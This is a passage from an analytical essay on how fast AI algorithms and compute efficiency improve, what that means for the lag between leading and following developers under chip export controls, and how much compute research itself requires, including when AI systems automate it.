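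A similar rate comes from nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, attributes about sixfold of that 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold saving, spread over seven years, works out to 1.9-fold a year.

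These models are tiny by current standards, and the comparisons mostly leave out post-training. Some methods also save more compute in larger runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So the low rates do not refute the higher ones, but they suggest that better algorithms alone, at a fixed scale, account for only a modest part of the total.

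For a follower today, threefold is probably too low, since that estimate comes mainly from pre-training and older models. Sixtyfold is probably too high, because the average behind it includes lines with implausible slopes. Ho's tenfold is a reasonable middle value, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a rate several times higher or lower.

### What reasoning models added

The largest recent gain came from reasoning models, which let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1, the first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which was probably its predecessor. The extra training most likely took less than 20 percent more compute. Epoch AI used a curve of scores against pre-training compute, as in the GPT-3 comparison, to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On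 GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, estimates of the gain ranged from none to a hundredfold, with a central value of about tenfold.

Only part of that is a true saving. Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. Without it, 3.7 Sonnet still showed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from training and threefold from thinking longer. Extended thinking takes much more compute, because it multiplied the number of tokens the model wrote by 10 to 20.

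The gain also varies by task. Reasoning models did no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. The gains were small for guessing where a photograph was taken and for writing fiction, and much larger for maths, where a program can check answers during training.

A one-time gain of this size can make the yearly trend look faster than it is. Suppose methods improve threefold a year for two years, with a single additional tenfold gain during that time. The total saving is 3 × 3 × 10, or 90-fold, which is about 9.5-fold a year. That rate is close to Ho's best guess, and the one-time gain may explain part of the gap between older and newer estimates. To sustain the faster rate, developers would have to keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

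### How fast models become cheaper to run

All the estimates so far are about training. The compute needed to run a model matters more for limiting how widely a rival can use AI. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the price per token, so longer reasoning counted as more expensive. At a fixed score, the price fell five- to tenfold a year.

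Some of that fall came from competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so sellers have little room to charge far above cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a saving of about threefold a year from better methods. At that rate, a follower could run roughly three times as many copies of an equally good model on the same chips a year later.

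*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines this estimate, at half the weight, with three studies of training that share the other half, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The combined figure is the most recent estimate, from October 2026, but it should not replace Ho's tenfold for training. One of the three training studies is about image recognition, and another counts only gains that do not depend on scale.

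The best models are still expensive to use, even though inference has become cheaper for a given level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the benchmarks on new models cost as much as before or more, because those models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. A follower gets the full saving if it settles for last year's capability, but it may save nothing if it wants to match the leader's current models.

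### Could a new kind of AI need far less compute?

These rates all describe improvements to one family of technology. A different approach might need much less compute, and the human brain is some evidence that this is physically possible. A common guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of one H100, though this could be off by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction. Twenty years at that speed is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-6's training run may have taken over a thousand times as much, and GPT-6 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

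If a developer found a method as efficient as the brain, 100 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do those 6 × 10^23 operations in about six months. Export controls could not prevent that, because several Chinese companies already have far more chips than that.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a shift of this kind, to systems that would not depend on training data and would need very little compute to reach general human-level ability. As part of its argument, the essay estimates that better learning algorithms have cut compute needs by a factor of less than ten since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data. It takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt an approach, so a new approach could also become efficient very quickly. The essay calls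 this weak evidence, and its author has no experience of training language models.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a shift is near. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but that evidence doesn't show engineers how to build a system that learns as efficiently. A child also starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the 20-year sum leaves out. Developers might need a lot of compute for experiments to find an equivalent starting point.

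The necessary compute has also been available for some time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the brain's 20-year total, and the model was far less capable than an adult. Many researchers have had the chips and the incentive to do better since then. Ho similarly argues in the Epoch AI review that innovations that would greatly improve AI without more training compute are probably hard to find, or someone would have found them already.

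AI forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimated the compute needed to train a system like the brain, had a median date of around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. The larger error was underestimating software progress, which may have made the forecast more than a decade too late. Moravec's first date was too early and Cotra's was probably too late, so a rough estimate of the brain's computing power has not been enough to predict when software will match the brain's abilities.

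A method as efficient as the brain would be a much bigger change than reasoning models were. The yearly rates would be little help in predicting it, because they come from models that all share the same basic design.

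## Do efficiency gains help the side with more compute or the side with less?

Efficiency gains help both sides. A developer with little compute can reach existing capabilities sooner, and a developer with a lot can reach capabilities that nobody had before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a model that could correctly label 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021, it cost $5. A student could then afford to train such a model, and a developer who still had $1,000 could train a better one.

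Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a constant budget. As methods improve, the large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. After further improvements the smaller company can do the same, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has trained models with newer capabilities that the other two can't match.

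Their measure of efficiency includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. Under export controls, a follower in China gets only part of that gain, because it can read about new methods but cannot freely buy the newest chips.

The performance effect keeps a leader ahead only if the leader keeps spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that leaders would. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, probably with much less training compute. In an interview with the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei predicted that several developers would soon make models of that quality very cheaply, and that several, probably including DeepSeek, would also spend much more to train much stronger ones. He thought DeepSeek's releases made export controls more important.

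Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But developers have mostly behaved as he predicted. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, whereas runs would have shrunk several-fold a year if developers had used better methods only to reduce compute. OpenAI did use less compute for GPT-5, but it carried out its largest run ever for GPT-6 a year later.

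### How far behind is the follower?

The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match what the leader can do now. A simple formula gives it:

lag in years = ln R / ln(c × s)

R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, c is the factor by which both sides' compute grows each year, and s is the factor by which software progress multiplies effective compute each year. After L years, the follower's effective compute has grown by a factor of (c × s)^L. The follower reaches the leader's present level when (c × s)^L = R, which gives L = log R / log(c × s). This formula assumes that R stays constant, and that every new method reaches both sides at once and saves them the same proportion of compute.

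The table uses a ratio of 10, which is close to some real gaps. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Compute growth per year | Software progress per year | Lag when R = 10 | Extra lag if R doubles from 6 to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 3× | 11 months | 3.3 months |
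| 4× | 10× | 7.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.3× | 3× | 20 months | 6 months |

Doubling the ratio adds the same number of months from any starting point, so going from 50 to 100 adds no more than going from 6 to 12. Stricter controls that double the ratio add only two or three months while compute is growing fourfold a year, and about six if that growth slows to 1.3-fold.

The follower's lag in months can shrink while the leader's advantage stays the same. When software progress speeds up from threefold to tenfold a year, the lag falls from 11 months to 7.5 because both sides make more progress each month, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. If the length of task an agent can complete grows with the 0.45th power of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, the leader's agents can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the follower's at either rate of software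 progress. Someone comparing only release dates might wrongly conclude that the follower is closing this gap.

The compute gap can also grow while the lag stays constant. If software progress sped up from threefold to tenfold and the lag stayed at 11 months, the compute ratio would have had to triple, from 10 to about 30. We can therefore infer little about the compute ratio from a lag in months unless we also know how fast the field was moving.

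### What if the follower only needs to reach a fixed level?

For denying a rival one dangerous capability, the compute ratio doesn't matter. Suppose the rival needs 100 times more effective compute than it has and its stock of chips is frozen, so that it can improve only through better methods:

- At threefold software progress a year, it gets there in 4.2 years.
- At tenfold, it takes two years.
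- At 1.3-fold, it takes 17.5 years.

If the rival can also increase its compute by 1.5-fold a year, through domestic production or smuggling, the 4.2 years become three.

The leader can use the time to prepare. If its compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold a year, its effective compute will have grown more than 30,000-fold when the rival reaches the threshold after 4.2 years. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model's help.

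A rate of 1.3-fold a year is lower than any of the main estimates of software progress. It could still be realistic for a rival whose compute stays fixed, if most of the measured progress benefits only developers who keep scaling up.

### Methods that save more compute at larger scale

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classifies some innovations as giving little benefit, or even doing harm, at low levels of compute. If such methods are common, the side with more compute gets more out of new ideas than the side with less.

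The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study by researchers at MIT. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components made little difference. A newer activation function (the calculation each artificial neuron applies to its input) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer schedule for adjusting the learning rate saved less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped, so four changes whose separate savings multiply to 3.4-fold saved only 1.3-fold together.

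The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced after 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to a few tens of millions of parameters. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The transformer's advantage grows because its error falls faster as compute increases. In the study's fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove falls with the 0.093rd power of compute for transformers and the 0.067th power for LSTMs. The ratio of these exponents is 1.39, so the transformer's advantage grows with the 0.39th power of compute. Ten times the compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

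Correcting the balance between model size and training text also saved more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The two rules work about equally well at around 10^20 FLOP, but above that the old one wastes more and more compute.

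The total efficiency gain since the LSTM is 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the study's figure for large training runs in 2025. The transformer contributes 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly tenfold, together making up 91 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other gains counted in the study combine to only about 2.5-fold over eight years.

This violates the lag formula's assumption that a new method saves both sides the same proportion of compute. Suppose that both sides already use transformers, their compute grows fourfold a year, and nobody invents anything else. Measured against the LSTM, software still seems to improve 1.7-fold a year, because each larger run gets more out of the transformer. With that rate and a tenfold compute gap, the formula gives a lag of 14 months. The true lag is 20 months, because the follower already has the leader's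 methods and can catch up only by increasing its compute tenfold. If its compute stayed fixed, it would never catch up. The leader's tenfold advantage in chips amounts to about a 24-fold advantage in effective compute, since it also gets 2.4 times as much benefit from the transformer.

All these figures depend on a long extrapolation from small experiments. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the study projects their results to about a million times as much compute. The final experiments ran for three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. A 25 percent change in the difference between the two slopes can put the estimated gain for 2023 as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. A later revision cut the central estimate for that year from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

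The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. When the researchers switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training, the LSTM's error fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, using eight times the compute lowers the error by about as much. Other settings could matter as much as dropout, and developers have spent far longer learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs.

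However, the study may have missed some scale dependence. It counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two later papers that both found the gain grows with compute. They disagree about its size, with one putting it at sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10^20. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed at some problems before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly. Filtering training data may work the other way, helping small runs and eventually harming very large ones.

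Forethought also reports that the 21,400-fold gain falls to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout, which lowers the annual gain from about 3.5-fold to 1.9-fold. At those rates, a developer that needed a hundredfold gain would wait 3.7 years with growing compute and 7.3 years with fixed compute. Even the slower rate comes mostly from the switch to transformers, which a follower today has already made.

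The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the size is very uncertain, especially for post-training and data, which the experiments left out. For a rival with few chips, the waiting times of 2 and 4.2 years are probably too short, because they are based on rates from an industry whose compute was growing quickly.

### Does extra compute eventually stop making a difference?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will let developers with small budgets nearly catch up. They use the scaling law

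error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is the floor on the error. One developer spends $1,000 on every model. Another starts with $1,000 and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year and from 2.8-fold software progress. With these numbers, the formula gives:

| Years since the start | Compute ratio | Difference in error |
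| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | more than 100 billion | 0.01 |

Nobody could increase spending that fast for 20 years, but the example shows how strong diminishing returns can be. The difference in error peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the compute ratio keeps growing. By then the big spender is close to the error floor and has little left to gain. With an older scaling law that has a flatter slope, the peak comes after about ten years.

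Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models and found mixed evidence. Models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But for models with similar numbers of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

The paper also limits its argument to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, which requires a limited number of skills. Reinforcement learning and artificially generated data could teach models things that are not in the text, and those methods have become much more important since the paper came out.

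A year later, the same researchers and two colleagues narrowed the claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap always closes in the long run on any measure that has a maximum, such as an exam score. The proof assumes that the follower's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even if more slowly than the leader's. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by just 0.7 as compute goes from 10^13 to 10^26 FLOP.

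Two measures of the same skill can therefore give opposite answers. Suppose a leader's model makes mistakes in 1 percent of the steps in a task. If mistakes fall with compute as in the scaling law above, the model of a follower with a tenth of the compute makes mistakes in about 1.4 percent. On a test of single steps, the two models score 99 and 98.6 percent. In a long task where every step has to go right, the leader's model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps and the follower's has an even chance of finishing 48. If both then cut their mistakes to a tenth, their test scores are nearly tied at 99.9 and 99.86 percent, but the gap in task length widens from 21 steps to 208, because the leader's model now has an even chance of finishing 693 steps and the follower's 485.

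Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. If a government cares about performance with no upper limit, restricting a rival's compute can maintain a lasting lead. If a fixed level is good enough for the rival's purpose, the restrictions only delay the rival. Both situations occur in chess. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger program gives no further advantage against people, but it still wins against weaker programs.

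Hacking also fits both descriptions. A model either can or cannot reliably help someone reproduce a known software vulnerability, and a follower's model will eventually be able to. But there is no obvious upper limit on how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly it can adapt to an active defender. In direct competition, even a small advantage can decide the outcome. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where being slightly faster than everyone else can be enough to take the profit.

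The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and the leader can pull further ahead before the gap starts to close. It is therefore weak evidence against using controls to preserve a lead for a few years, but stronger evidence against relying on them to deny a particular capability permanently.

### Can a follower get more out of new methods than the leader?

A follower could do better than the lag formula predicts if new methods helped it more than they helped the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or learning from the leader's models.

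Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute are more likely to innovate faster. The transformer, reasoning models and the first scaling laws for language models all came from Google or OpenAI. Rich companies can also pay more for talent. Researchers early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But a shortage of chips also encourages invention, because companies with little compute have to look for savings and lose less money when a risky idea fails in a small training run. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute.

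Methods can spread quickly from the developer that found them to others, which Epoch AI calls a spillover. In its clearest example, a small academic team in 2021 came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored 80 on a standard accuracy test, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

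But spillovers also help the leader, especially when followers publish their models and methods. Followers also still need to do research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Economists have found that when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That figure doesn't translate directly into compute, but it isn't evidence of a benefit large enough to cancel a tenfold gap.

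Copying also takes time. If the follower learns each new method d years after the leader, the lag becomes

lag in years = (ln R + d × ln s) / ln(c × s)

With a tenfold compute ratio, fourfold compute growth and threefold software progress, a six-month delay lengthens the lag from 11 months to 14. With tenfold software progress, the delay lengthens it from 7.5 months to 11. Secrecy therefore lengthens the lag more when methods are improving quickly. Developers have also become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but published almost none of that information about GPT-4 in 2023.

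Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If training took three months, the leader's effective compute would nearly double in that time, assuming its compute grows fourfold and its software efficiency threefold each year.

The follower's best chance of gaining more than the leader is to learn from the leader's models, mainly through distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this narrows the compute gap several-fold but doesn't close a tenfold one. If distillation let the follower reach the same capability with a third of the compute, the leader's effective compute advantage would fall from 10 times to 3.3 times, and the follower's lag from 11 months to about six. The follower would still depend on the leader to build the stronger model first.

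Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though they might if they find another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The evidence is mostly individual cases and rough estimates, but the argument holds up reasonably well, because a follower can cancel a tenfold disadvantage only with a tenfold efficiency gain that the leader doesn't also get.

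## Does finding better algorithms itself take compute?

Finding better algorithms takes compute because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. They train models with and without a new method, usually at several sizes, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. So even if AI progress came to depend more on better methods and less on bigger training runs, a shortage of chips could still slow a rival by limiting how many ideas it can test. How much it would slow the rival depends on how much compute the tests need and whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips.

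### How much compute goes into experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and less than a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on trial runs, basic research, artificial training data and models that never came out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. (Z.ai is another name for Zhipu AI.)

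| | R&D compute spending over a year | Share for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These shares are rough. OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo models are excluded. The figures also measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

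The same seems to be true of GPT-6. At $2 an hour for an H100, using the GPT-6 cluster would cost about $1.1 billion for 90 days or about $2.2 billion for six months. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, the GPT-6 run would account for 4 to 9 percent of research and training spending.

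A follower should be able to skip many experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. Spending on experiments also doesn't prove that all of them were necessary.

### Which innovations could researchers have found with few chips?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past innovations took to develop. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, read the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on, and listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in pre-training. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware that ran them.

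Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, counting every model its inventors trained for the paper. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could do that in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. These are typically faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model, although the tests may require many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, for example.

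Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. They could have developed about half with total operations capped at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and also about half with hardware capped at eight H100s. Barnett concludes that only very tight restrictions would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

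That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The study counts every innovation equally, but the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the efficiency gain measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The transformer took little compute to develop, which supports Barnett, but finding the Chinchilla correction required training models of many sizes.

Barnett also counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The figures leave out failed ideas, later tests at larger scale, innovations that closed companies did not publish, and all post-training work. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The compute researchers needed could be lower than these figures, because with fewer chips they would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

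The experiments are also getting bigger. Excluding those that used negligible compute, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s running for a month. A Chinese company with 10,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could run ten such projects at once, or 120 a year. Even if only one in ten succeeded, the company would produce 12 innovations a year. It could therefore still do research, though it would have no chips left for anything else.

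### Ideas that small experiments miss

Some ideas look useless until researchers try them in a large model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates compute-dependent advances, which are much like the scale-dependent innovations described earlier, from compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute needed to reach a given performance with the old method divided by the compute needed with the new one. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

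From published results, they estimate that the advances that need scale bring the largest gains. Three advances they classify as compute-dependent are the transformer, with a gain of 20 to 50, mixture-of-experts, with 7 to 11, and sparse attention, which lets a model compare each word with only some of the earlier ones, with about 5 to 7. Two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range) and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), each have a gain of about 1.7.

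To check the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, trained each model for 50,000 steps, and measured how quickly it reached the unmodified model's error.

| Change | Type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
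| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a model is running. FlashAttention does the same calculation as standard attention but moves less data inside the chip, so it barely reduces the number of operations. It still cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

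Sparse attention and multi-query attention noticeably hurt the smaller model and hardly hurt the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances also changed with scale, falling by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these advances would soon provide no benefit. The figures for sparse attention in the larger model are also inconsistent. The model with sparse attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a gain above 1 under the paper's definition, not 0.96. The experiments used only two tiny models and short training runs, so they can't show how any of these methods would perform at the frontier.

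They do illustrate why researchers want compute for larger tests. Someone with only enough compute to test the smaller model would have rejected sparse attention and overestimated the benefit of the last three changes. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls may slow progress but can't stop it, because researchers could keep finding compute-independent advances even if the supply of compute stopped growing. That seems right, although those advances might be much smaller than the ones researchers would miss without more compute.

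### How much slower is research with a fifth of the compute?

Barnett's caps treat each innovation as either possible or impossible. In practice a developer with fewer chips can still test most ideas, but not as many of them at once. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

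speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means research work by people or AI systems, and compute means the computing power a company uses for research and development. With a fifth of the compute and the same labour, progress runs at 0.2^0.45, or 0.485, of its former speed, which is about 2.1 times slower. Threefold software progress a year would become 1.7-fold, and tenfold would become threefold. To regain its original speed, the company would need 3.7 times as much labour.

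The rival described earlier, with a frozen stock of chips, needed a hundredfold efficiency gain to reach a dangerous capability, which would take 4.2 years at threefold progress a year. If it had to find every method itself, with a fifth of the compute that produces that rate, it would take 8.6 years. If it could copy everything from others, it would take about 4.2 years plus the delay in copying. A shortage of experiment compute therefore matters much more if the leaders can keep their methods secret.

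The exponents are judgements, not measurements, and the formula also assumes a particular answer to how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and it rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. A more general version is

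speed = (0.55 × labour^r + 0.45 × compute^r)^(1/r)

where both inputs start at 1 and the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). Cutting compute to a fifth then gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | How many times slower | Labour needed to restore the old speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.7× |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would bring progress back to only 44 percent of its former speed. With an elasticity of 2, a country with plenty of skilled people could make up the loss by roughly doubling its research staff.

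Nobody has established the true value. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that this debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments would be the best way to improve them, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Researchers can probably make up for a modest compute shortage fairly easily by planning more carefully and running smaller tests. Larger shortages should be harder to make up for, since some questions about large models can be answered only by training large models.

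### What changes if AI systems do the research?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Because these systems run on chips, the research then needs compute for labour as well as for experiments, and a chip shortage slows it more than if people did all the work.

If AI systems do all the research, a company with a fifth of the compute can run only a fifth as many experiments and a fifth as many AI researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, it progresses five times more slowly. That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If the workforce's contribution grows only with the square root of its size, the slowdown is about 3.2 times, still worse than the 2.1 times with human researchers.

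Running the AI researchers might take only a small part of a company's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run them, 35 percent for their experiments and 20 percent to generate artificial training data. A follower could have enough compute to run the AI researchers long before it had enough for them to do as many experiments as the leader's.

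If the leader has the better models, it would also have better AI researchers. Epoch AI points out that this could widen the gap in capability even while the compute ratio stays fixed. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both increase their compute equally fast. If automated research raised the leader's software progress from threefold to ninefold a year, and the follower stayed at threefold because it could not copy the new methods, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow from 10 times to 30 times after one year and 90 times after two.

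But automated research could make new hardware less important. A more efficient AI system can run as more copies on the same chips, those copies can find further efficiency gains, and the cycle can repeat without anyone buying another chip. Export controls would not stop this cycle in a country that already had enough chips to start it.

Whether the loop would accelerate depends on how quickly efficiency gains become harder to find. A threefold gain in efficiency lets a company run three times as many AI researchers. With experiment compute fixed and the same square-root assumption, research becomes about 1.35 times as fast. If the next threefold gain takes more than 1.35 times as much research as the previous one, each round takes longer than the last. This calculation omits two effects that would speed up the loop. The AI researchers would also become more skilled, and better methods could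 let some experiments use less compute.

The need for compute to run experiments could limit algorithmic progress even if labour were unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5, an infinite supply of AI researchers would make progress only 2.2 times as fast as today unless the compute for experiments also grew. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell identified another possible limit, which is that even millions of automated researchers might be unable to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results well enough to keep progress accelerating.

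### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI progress at Anthropic is probably accelerating. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

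The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

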